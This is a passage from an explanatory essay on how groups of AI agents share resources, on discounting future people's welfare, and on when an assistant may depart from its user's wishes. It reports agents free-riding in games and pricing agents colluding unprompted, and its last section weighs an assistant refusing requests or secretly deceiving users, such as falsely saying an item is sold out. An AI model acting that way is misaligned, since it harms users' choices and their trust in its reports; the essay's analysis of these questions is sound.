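| The name of the less crowded road | 64 min | Split fairly evenly |
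| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

The one-sentence warning added about half an hour to the average trip. Agents that chose by coin flip each morning would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

The agents' crowding onto one road was not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by switching alone. An even split is one, because an agent that switched would be the 26th driver on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60. But with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69. Any of the 47 could have saved this time by switching alone, yet on an average day only about 7% of agents changed roads. The researchers continued the runs to day 100, and none of the runs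 recovered.

The agents seem to have stayed where they were to avoid a crowd on the other road, and the crowd never came because the others stayed too. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. The agents didn't correct the mistake with experience. In groups of 20, an agent that happened to get a fast trip almost always went back to the slow road the next day.

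Giving agents different messages reduced the average travel time. It was 65 minutes when 5 agents in a group of 20 received the warning and the other 15 received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. Too many agents chose the quicker road when they saw only travel times, and too few chose it when they received the warning, so mixing the messages partly canceled out the two errors.

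Other models reacted in the same direction but usually less strongly. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled on one road. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70 or 75, depending on the setting, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning at its default level, crowded onto one road even when it received only the tip.

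### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in groups of 20, who earned a bonus for shorter trips. Trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the groups balanced between roads, although the experiment didn't test this.

Another 240 people then played in groups that included AI agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning.

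| Group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road and 5 people on the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, which is close to what happened. The group average of 71 minutes is better than the 96 minutes of a group made up only of agents, but it doesn't show that the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's.

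This reverses the usual worry about direct alignment, that an agent will serve its user at other people's expense. If these agents had been commuting for real users, those users would have had the longest trips. The researchers caution that the game only assigned travel times to seats, and that they filled groups with more people before groups with fewer, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the agents' choices were so predictable that people could take advantage of them without knowing how many agents there were. Whether a group had 5 agents or 15, people guessed on average that about two-thirds of the players were AI.

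### Server capacity that nobody used

The same research team found that agents can also waste a resource that has just become more plentiful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one computing job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable.

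The agents first had to discover that A could recover. In a test where they had seen no successful request at A, neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 ever tried it in 1,152 decisions unless the instructions explained that it might recover. In the full game, adding a 69-word explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7% under one set of conditions.

Knowing about the recovery created a different problem, because the agents could all crowd onto the same server. In the key test, nine jobs remained with one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Every agent saw a record of a recent success at A. If all nine chose A, they finished only six jobs and left B idle. Each agent then had a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but would have been certain to succeed at B, so, as on the roads, a single agent could have gained by switching.

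Agents that choose independently can't guarantee the ideal split, but if each chose A with a probability of about 74%, the group would finish 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models reached that average after seeing the record. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favored the smaller one, and finished 4.9 jobs.

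The researchers then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts.

| Jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for everyone | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
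| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A about equally often whether the agents had the same number or different ones (160 and 158 times out of 216), yet its groups finished two more jobs when the numbers differed. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that similarity itself can cause the loss. Different numbers didn't help Haiku, which kept choosing A regardless of the number. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had an extra round, because A could then handle all the jobs by itself.

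Similarity between agents can also be useful. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers around 53,000 plays of various games, reports that two copies of a model tend to settle on the same action. This raises their joint payoff when they need to match, as when two people must pick the same meeting place, and lowers it when they need to differ.

### Selfish agents in small and large groups

In the road and server games, better-coordinated agents could have helped their users without anyone making a sacrifice. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which users' interests conflict. In one, each agent can keep 1 point or put it into a fund, which doubles it and divides the result equally among the group. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points instead of 1. But an agent gets back only half a point from its own contribution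 in a group of 4, and about 0.03 points in a group of 64.

The researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user, and to turn them into short programs. Running groups of up to 256 agents therefore took little compute. Outcomes generally got worse as the share of selfish strategies grew, though by different amounts. In the fund game, groups of Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated a good deal, while GPT's did about as badly as the game allows. Public-spirited strategies didn't always do well either. In a game about harvesting a renewable stock, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's public-spirited strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

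Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows the users' final total welfare, from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group | 57% | 23% |
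| Harvesting a renewable stock | 91% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and these can do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 hardly ever consists entirely of such agents, so users copy whoever took advantage of the rest. The agents couldn't communicate or build a reputation, and the users cared only about their scores. The researchers present the results as signs of risk, not as predictions, and suggest that large deployments may need rules or channels that support cooperation.

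Agents may cooperate without responding to the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models played a disaster-prevention game with partners whose scripted moves meant that any contribution would lose money. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model adopted it, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Testing a group of copies of one model can't reveal this failure to adapt, because a fixed habit and a sensible response may look the same there. An agent that gives up its user's money when this can no longer help anyone isn't serving the user or the group.

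### A shared energy reserve

Agents may also exhaust a resource because they give too little weight to the future. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that produced solar power by day and were each 2.75 kWh short at night. The households could draw on a shared reserve, which renewed itself fastest when half full. Copies of one model ran the households, each with instructions to keep its own household's electricity on throughout the run. The copies couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

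The researchers kept the total shortfall at 11 kWh a round and varied how fast the reserve could renew itself. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when renewal could cover the shortfall. When renewal could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they drew too much. The reserve dropped below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and its average deficit relative to that level was 39% to 58% over the whole run, depending on the model. This undermined the service the agents were supposed to protect, because the households then had to buy more backup power from the grid.

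To find out whether this was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated which single policy a planner would choose for all four households to maximize their total service. The planner cut some flexible use and kept the reserve at or above its most productive level. They also calculated what would happen if each household considered only its own service. These households preserved the reserve too when each round's service counted 95% as much as the previous round's, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the AI agents did.

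So the conflict between households doesn't explain the depletion by itself. The agents behaved like people who discount the future steeply, although their instructions gave them no reason to. The calculation considers only households that follow the same fixed policy in every round, and it doesn't rule out another stable outcome in which each household drains the reserve because it expects the others to. It also describes the agents' behavior without showing how the models arrived at it.

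An earlier experiment had comparable results. In the 2024 paper *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues found that most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. Those models are long out of date, but some of the strongest models of late 2026 have a similar problem.

### Learning to leave the work to others

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of the same model played each game five times in a row under the same rules, and each agent kept notes between rounds. In the river game, agents score points by picking apples. Cleaning the river earns no points, but apples grow only if someone does it.

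Nearly every model did better in the second round than in the first, as the agents worked out the rules. But the cleaning then fell to fewer and fewer agents. This can be a sensible division of labor, and Opus and Gemma 4 kept the river clean and their scores high. Four other models, including GPT-6 Sol, cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The agents discovered this conflict of interest through experience, since each saw only its own apples and not how much those apples depended on the cleaning.

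In the orchard game, apples grow back only while others remain nearby. Every team eventually stripped the orchard bare. Opus kept its orchard alive much longer than the other models by waiting for apples to regrow. After the second round, though, its agents began to write that holding back didn't benefit them, because the others took the apples they left.

The researchers also had five different models play together. In the river game, Opus kept cleaning even though it had recorded in its notes that another player never did. The mixed team picked more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one, but Opus itself earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard game, Opus gave up and picked as fast as the rest. Guo and colleagues used only three sets of hidden rules for each game, so the ranking of the models is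 uncertain. The results still suggest that one considerate agent can sometimes maintain a shared good, to its user's disadvantage, but can't protect a resource that everyone else is free to take.

### Do more capable agents do worse?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the effect of making agents more sophisticated depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve only some of them at once, such as charging points for electric cars. Johnson adds features to the agents one at a time: different underlying models, learning from past results, and a tendency to form groups. The more sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more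 than that.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and "intelligence" here means variety, learning and grouping rather than skill at reasoning. The simplest population, which did best under scarcity, didn't use a language model. It was a calculation in which each agent flips a coin weighted by the share of agents that the resource can serve, a number that agents in the other populations never saw. Even this rule would overload two charging points shared by seven cars about a third of the time. Identical agents that learned did worst under scarcity, which fits the evidence from the roads and servers. Johnson also cites work by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game.

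Other experiments don't show a consistent pattern. Opus, the strongest model in *OpenSocialJax*, did best in both games when it played with its own copies. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's commute got shorter, but GPT-6 Luna's groups got stuck. So how well a model performs alone doesn't reliably predict how a thousand copies of it will share a resource.

### From games to real services

Small changes in these games can have large effects. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) says that its results, like those of much work in the field, depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. The road experiment instructed every agent to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another. Results can vary even when the prompts are identical. In the server experiment, the share of requests that Luna sent to server A when it saw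 no success record varied from 27% to 52% between batches collected in the same month.

The games also leave out much of what keeps real services working. In most of them, agents chose between two or three options, couldn't communicate, and faced no prices or limits on use. When many computers retry a failed request, engineers already add random delays so that they don't all retry at once. An operator that controls every agent can also assign each a different task, much as a single program scheduled all the devices in the German electricity simulation. Separate companies can't do this without sharing information, and a random delay doesn't stop a user who gains by taking more.

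The mechanism in these games is the part that best carries over to real systems. If many agents respond to the same information in the same way, and the resource can't serve them all, some capacity will go to waste, whether they are choosing roads or servers. The games can't show how often this happens in practice. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that play in such games predicts how well teams of agents perform in scientific work. That supports using games as tests, but a team with a common task differs from agents that serve rival users.

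Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers, programs that collect training data for language models, which sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. This looks like a conflict of interest, since each crawler's operator gained from the downloads while the traffic harmed the websites and their other visitors.

Navigation apps have advised large numbers of drivers for years, and Jane Macfarlane argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2019 that their spread was causing traffic chaos. An app company could send some of its users down one road and some down another, which 50 separate agents can't arrange. But users who regularly got the slower road would have a reason to change apps, so sending users down different roads to avoid giving them all the same advice could create a conflict of interest.

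With pricing software, similar behavior can benefit the companies that use it and harm their customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents colluded or divided up a market without explicit instructions to do so. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied older pricing software at German gas stations, where it became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how the stations set prices.

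## Future people and sustainability

An AI system that learns from its users' clicks, ratings and canceled subscriptions has no data on what someone born in 2120 will want. Drivers who overpay for gasoline because of pricing software produce data when they complain, drive less or find a cheaper station, but people who are not yet born cannot react to the warming from that gasoline.

More users or better surveys would not fill this gap. Suppose a valley has 1,000 residents today and will have 1,000 different ones in a century. Pumping its aquifer dry would give each current resident 2 units of welfare and take 5 from each future resident. Every current resident wants to pump, even on reflection, and would vote for it. An AI system that did what they wanted would cause a net loss of 3,000 units.

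Current residents may care about later ones, but the system then counts future people's welfare only as much as living people care about it. If each current resident gives one future resident 10% of the weight she gives herself, pumping still looks worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units to her. She would oppose it only if that weight were above 40%. Some people argue that a government may give the future less weight if most voters want it to. Healthcare Economist recounts that Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit replied in 1992 that this harms future generations, who are not among the voters.

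A policy on energy or transport affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century different people will have been born because of it. This complicates the idea of harming future people, and philosophers call it the non-identity problem. If the valley keeps its aquifer, the residents who benefit may be people who would not have existed otherwise, so pumping may leave no particular person worse off. Many philosophers still think that a policy is worse if the people who live under it have worse lives, whoever they are. The calculations below also compare the welfare of whoever is alive at each date.

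### How the Ramsey rule works

A government that wants to count later people has to decide how much a benefit to them is worth today. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which it reduces the weight of future benefits and costs. A common starting point is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

*r* = ρ + η*g*

Here *r* is the social discount rate, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The number η describes how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra euro adds half as much welfare for someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it adds a quarter as much. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, reduces the weight of people's welfare just because they live later.

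The welfare a person gains from an extra euro is proportional to *C*^(−η), where *C* is their consumption. If consumption grows at rate *g*, it is e^(*gt*) times as high after *t* years, so an extra euro then adds e^(−η*gt*) times as much welfare as it does now. If the government also multiplies the welfare of people *t* years away by e^(−ρ*t*), a euro in *t* years counts e^(−(ρ + η*g*)*t*) times as much as a euro today. The weight of a euro therefore falls at a yearly rate of ρ + η*g*.

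The best-known dispute over discount rates concerns climate change. The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this conclusion depended on giving the distant future nearly full weight. He favored modest cuts at first and sharper ones later. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Stern's rate at 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%. Nordhaus's rate is also often given as 5.5%, which assumes faster growth.

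| | ρ | η | *g* | *r* | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus, 1.5% growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 12,300 |
| Nordhaus, 2% growth | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4,700 |

A benefit 100 years from now is worth about 53 times as much today at a discount rate of 1.4% as at 5.5%. Suppose that overheating a house for one winter does 1,000 euros of climate damage in 100 years, and the owner would pay 50 euros for the extra warmth. A home assistant that weighs the damage against her comfort would turn the heating down at Stern's rate of 1.4%, because the damage counts as 249 euros today. At 5.5% it counts as less than 5 euros, so the assistant would leave the heating on. An assistant that learns only from the owner's behavior gives the damage no weight unless she cares about it.

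### Later people may be richer

Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's rate and 5.5% come from pure time preference. The rest comes from η*g*, which Drupp and colleagues call the wealth effect. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will consume about seven times as much as people today. With η at 2, an extra euro will then add about a fiftieth as much welfare as it does now. Someone can discount future consumption for this reason and still hold that a person born in 2120 matters as much as a person alive today.

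This reason for discounting disappears if later people are not richer. If consumption fell by 1% a year, with ρ at 0.1% and η at 2, the social discount rate would be −1.9%. A benefit of 1 million in 100 years would then be worth about 6.8 million today. The wealth effect also depends on how rich the people who gain or lose will be, rather than on average wealth. The world as a whole may be far richer in a century while the families who lose their homes to floods are still poor.

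Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate too, because an extra euro is most valuable if growth turns out to be low. Drupp and colleagues give a version of the formula that subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With η at 2 and σ at 4%, this lowers the rate by about half a percentage point. The reduction could be larger if a lasting economic collapse is possible.

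If η is as high as 2, an extra euro adds 100 times as much welfare for one person as for someone who consumes ten times as much. Anyone who uses that value to give rich descendants less weight also has a strong reason to support large transfers to poor people now.

### Does welfare count less because it comes later?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyment less weight than earlier enjoyment. Parfit's *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), the best-known defense of this view, argues that distance in time has no moral importance in itself. Later effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, and invested money can earn a return, but these are separate considerations, and none of them always grows at a fixed rate each year. A government that cares about uncertainty should discount uncertain effects, even those expected next week.

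Pure time preference has its most disturbing results when lives are at stake. Parfit mentions deaths from escaped radiation as a harm that people now might impose on later generations. At a ρ of 1.5%, preventing one such death today would count for as much as preventing about 1,700 deaths 500 years from now. The wealth effect can't justify this ratio, because being rich doesn't reduce what someone loses by dying of radiation poisoning.

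The return on money is harder to dismiss. If investments earn 5.5% a year, 4,700 euros invested today will grow to about a million in a century, so it seems wasteful to spend 100,000 on a project that gives later people the same million. Parfit accepts this reasoning for money that can be reinvested, but not for benefits such as health or a clean environment. The argument also requires someone to make the investment and leave it alone for the century. If people spend the whole 100,000 on holidays instead, later generations get neither the project nor the million.

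Nordhaus makes a related argument that ρ and η should together fit what people earn and save. If capital returns 5.5% and consumption grows by 2%, an η of 1 requires a ρ of 3.5%, an η of 2 requires 1.5%, and an η of 3 requires −0.5%. Stern's low values for both don't fit those returns. This is a serious objection to using his values to forecast how people will save. It is less convincing as an argument about what people owe to later generations, because market interest rates, like clicks, reflect only the choices of people who are already alive.

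One reason to use a small positive ρ is that humanity might not survive. Stern's 0.1% represents the annual chance of an extinction that climate policy could not affect. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on similar grounds and finds that this rate will tend to be lower than rates based on people's behavior. This kind of discount reflects the probability that later people will exist, so it is compatible with the view that they matter equally if they do.

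Special obligations might justify a higher rate. People may give their own children more weight than strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren more than their distant descendants. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers mostly favor a zero rate because they have neglected reasons of this kind. He also discusses Parfit's objection that such ties don't justify discounting grave harms. A woman may pay for her daughter's schooling instead of a stranger's, but loving her daughter doesn't entitle her to poison the stranger. A constant yearly discount also doesn't match the way family ties weaken. Someone born in 400 years is hardly more of a stranger than someone born in 300, yet a constant ρ of 1.5% gives the later person less than a quarter of the earlier person's weight.

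The remaining argument is that a rate near zero would require people now to give up too much. Nordhaus imagines scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onward. He says that Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it, which he considers absurd. The formula seems to give roughly half that figure. With η at 1, losing 0.01% of consumption reduces people's welfare by the same amount however rich they are, so only ρ reduces the weight of future losses. A permanent loss starting now would then count as 1,000 years of losses, and the delay until 2200 reduces this to about 820. At 0.01% each, they would justify paying about 8% of one year's consumption, which is still a lot to pay to prevent a loss that nobody would notice in any single year.

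Someone who finds this demand excessive can say that there is a limit to what any generation must give up for others, just as there is a limit to what a person must give to charity. She doesn't have to conclude that later welfare counts for less. Both the limit and a discount rate would protect people now from extreme sacrifices, but the discount rate would also permit them to leave leaking nuclear waste behind.

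### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues asked over 200 experts what discount rate a public body should use for benefits more than a century away. The experts, chosen for their publications on discounting, recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. They agreed more about which rates they could accept. Over three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The choice within that range still matters, because a benefit of 1 million in 100 years is worth about 370,000 today at 1% and 52,000 at 3%.

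They also disagreed about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate. Some wanted to account for uncertainty or the rising value of scarce natural goods, and others wanted separate requirements for fairness or sustainability.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) report in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that philosophers also strongly support a discount rate of 2%. They put both groups' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model, and the results supported emissions cuts in line with United Nations targets. Only 29 philosophers took part, all with expertise in discounting, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. The shared number is useful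 to a government that needs to choose one, but it doesn't settle the ethical question, since the two groups reached it by different arguments.

### Weak and strong sustainability

A discounted sum can favor a plan that leaves later people much worse off than people today if the gains now are large enough. Sustainability rules out such plans by setting a minimum standard, which is to meet present wants without leaving later people less able to live well. There are two main views of what this requires.

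Weak sustainability requires each generation to leave behind at least as much total capital as it inherited. Capital includes machines and buildings, people's skills and knowledge, and natural assets such as forests. A generation may use up one kind if it builds enough of another. Under strong sustainability, some natural assets have no substitute, so each generation must preserve them however much else it builds.

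The two views give different answers when a loss is irreversible. Suppose a town can sell a peat bog that took thousands of years to form, and spend the money on schools worth 30 million euros to later residents. The bog stores carbon and prevents floods, and these services are worth 1 million euros a year. Once a company digs up the peat, nobody can restore the bog within any period that matters to the town. If the bog counts as irreplaceable, the sale fails the strong test regardless of how much the schools are worth.

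Whether selling the bog passes the weak test depends on the discount rate. A benefit of 1 million a year forever is worth 1 million divided by the rate, or about 18 million at 5.5% and 71 million at 1.4%. The town may sell at the first rate but not at the second. However, if the bog's services gain 3% in value each year because so few bogs remain, they are worth 40 million even at 5.5%, and the sale fails the test at that rate too. The weak test therefore relies on the same disputed judgments as the Ramsey rule.

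The strong test avoids this problem, but its defenders have to say which natural assets are irreplaceable. If the test protected every natural asset, no town could drain a malarial marsh or open a copper mine, and later people might be poorer and sicker. Defenders of strong sustainability therefore often limit it to "critical" natural capital, such as a stable climate, that people can't live well without.

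Even supporters of the weak view have a reason to wait when a decision is irreversible. Suppose the bog is equally likely to be worth 10 million or 45 million, and the town will learn which in a few years. Its average value is 27.5 million, so selling it for schools worth 30 million looks slightly better. But if the town waits, it can sell the bog if it is worth 10 million and keep it if it is worth 45 million, for an average of 37.5 million. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 7.5 million. An AI agent that takes an irreversible step as soon as it looks worthwhile on average would lose the gain from waiting.

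### What happened when homes got smart thermostats

Emissions from household heating and cooling affect future people, and researchers have tested automated controls in real homes. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomized experiments with 1,385 California households in 2012 and 2013. The researchers offered about half of the households a free thermostat that followed a schedule, compared the owner's settings with those of similar homes, and could be controlled from a phone.

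Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas for homes like these. The thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, and both changes could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for electricity runs from about a 4% decrease to a 4% increase, so the experiments could easily have missed a saving of 1.3%. The interval for gas excludes the predicted 4.0% saving.

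The schedules were energy-efficient. Households set the heating to about 18 °C on average, below the 20 °C that the US Department of Energy recommended. But they overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these overrides undid the savings. Engineers had missed this in their estimates because they assumed people would leave an efficient schedule alone.

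This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it, because researchers randomly assigned the thermostats, not the overrides. Brandon and colleagues warn against treating this part of their analysis as causal. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than homes without the device. But households that overrode their schedules less than the median did not use significantly less than those homes. The tenth of households with the most overrides used about 32% more, perhaps because they felt the cold and would have turned up any thermostat.

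As with the home battery, it is unclear whether the schedules or the overrides better reflected what these people wanted, because an override could be a passing urge or a sensible response to an unexpectedly cold evening. In either case, a thermostat that learned from overrides would use more energy.

### Automation that reduced energy use

Other experiments found savings when thermostats responded to prices that changed during the day. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 thermostats in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity when demand is high. In August 2019, the thermostat company Ecobee encouraged a random group of owners to turn on a feature that cooled the house while power was cheap and let it get warmer when power was expensive. Users could choose how strongly the feature responded, or switch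 it off.

The feature cut air-conditioner running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%, between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. It left homes only 0.20 to 0.25 °F further from the temperature their owners preferred, and two-thirds of households had no added discomfort, mostly because nobody was home. Overriding the thermostat canceled out that day's savings, but users rarely did it. Each household saved 1.6 to 2.2 kWh a day, worth less than 30 Canadian cents. Automation helps because few people would adjust a thermostat by hand for that amount.

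Several differences could explain why this feature worked and the California thermostats did not. The Ontario households had a financial reason to save at particular times, and the feature did not depend on them changing their schedules. They had also owned smart thermostats for at least a year and had volunteered to share their data, so they may have been unusually willing to cooperate. In California, homes with the new thermostats did use 4% less electricity than the others on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power.

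Reducing peak electricity use doesn't always reduce emissions. *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* reports a large randomized trial in which smart thermostats cut use at expensive times by up to 48%, but households moved much of it to other hours. This shift helps future people only if the power at those hours is cleaner or total use falls. A thermostat that minimizes the bill doesn't account for emissions unless the electricity price includes their cost. Like the AI agents that drained a shared energy reserve, it can neglect future people without being instructed to.

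Shopping recommenders are harder to judge, because sales alone don't show their effect on resources. Suppose better recommendations raise orders from 100 to 110 and cut the share that customers return from 30% to 20%. The total number of parcels, including returns, barely changes, from 130 to 132. But customers keep 88 items instead of 70. Whether this is wasteful depends on how long people use the items and whether they replace other purchases. An experiment would have to follow households for a year or more and record what they bought elsewhere and what they threw away.

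AI systems also use electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers, which do much other work besides AI, had used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected this to more than double by 2030. Google said in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. The electricity that one Ontario household saved in a day would power roughly 7,000 to 9,000 such requests. Google's figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a single short answer. Still, an assistant that controls a home's heating or cooling can easily affect emissions more through the temperature it chooses than through the electricity it uses.

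## When an AI system should depart from what its user wants

An assistant that runs a home's heating could cut emissions by keeping the house a degree cooler than the owner asked. It could tell her how much the extra degree adds to emissions and let her decide, or start at the lower temperature and let her change it. It could also refuse to go above 20 °C, or display 22 °C while heating to 21 °C. All of these depart from doing as she says, but they differ in how much choice they leave her and in whether she knows what the assistant is doing.

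### Informing, changing the default, declining and steering

Suppose Tom has told his assistant that he is saving for a training course. He then asks it to buy a 600-euro games console on credit, which will cost him 750 euros in the end. Only Tom bears that cost. Nina asks her agent to book tables at four restaurants for Saturday and cancel three an hour before, so that she can decide at the last minute where to eat. She pays nothing, but the restaurants lose customers and other diners find them full. One person's spare bookings hardly matter, but millions of agents could make them every week.

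The assistant can inform its user. If it tells Tom that the credit adds 150 euros and delays his course, he has a reason to reconsider, because he will pay the extra money himself. Information is less likely to change Nina's mind, because she may already know that her spare bookings inconvenience others, and she still gains from them.

An AI system can change the default. Tom's assistant might wait until the next morning to order the console unless he says he wants it now. This gives an urge time to pass and delays him only briefly if he still wants the console, but it won't stop him if the urge is strong enough to make him say "now." Nina's agent might book one table unless she asks for more. If most users don't care much about having a choice, this prevents most of the spare bookings, and people with a good reason can still make them.

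The agent can decline. Refusing Tom's request overrides a legal choice about his own money, and he can buy the console himself in five minutes. Declining is easier to justify with Nina because her request would leave other people worse off, though it achieves little if she switches to another agent.

Finally, the assistant can secretly steer the user. It might tell Tom that the console is sold out, or book Nina one table and say that the other restaurants were full. The result may be good, but neither of them can object to a decision they don't know about, and if they find out, they will have to doubt everything else the assistant tells them. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rejects a form of this. It says that if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear and not pass off weaker work as its best.

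A default can also steer users if they never learn that they had another option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended helpful defaults in *Nudge* (2008). To judge such steering, they borrowed a test from John Rawls that asks whether those responsible would be willing to defend the policy in public. A company could openly defend booking one table by default, but not the lie about the console, which works only if Tom doesn't know about it.

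### The case for departing, and how often it goes wrong

The argument for intervening with Tom relies on his own aims. He said he wanted the course, so an assistant that mentions it serves him better than one that ignores it. The argument for intervening with Nina relies on the harm her choice does to others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a person to act against her will only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. An assistant that declines a request doesn't force anyone to do anything, but Mill's principle helps explain why declining seems more acceptable with Nina than with Tom.

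Mill's principle is hard to apply to small, widely spread harms, because almost everything affects someone else. A single booking at a popular restaurant keeps another diner out. If any harm to others justified refusal, the agent couldn't book Nina a table. It therefore has to weigh the benefit against the harm. Because it gives the same answer to everyone who asks, it has to count the total harm from all those answers.

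One could object that departing from what Tom wants is paternalistic, because he is an adult and the money is his. The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for him. Perhaps he sees his friends mainly by playing games with them online, and the course can wait. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being vary between cultures, and don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. The assistant can avoid some of this problem by relying on aims Tom has stated, but he has many aims and may not have told it about his friends.

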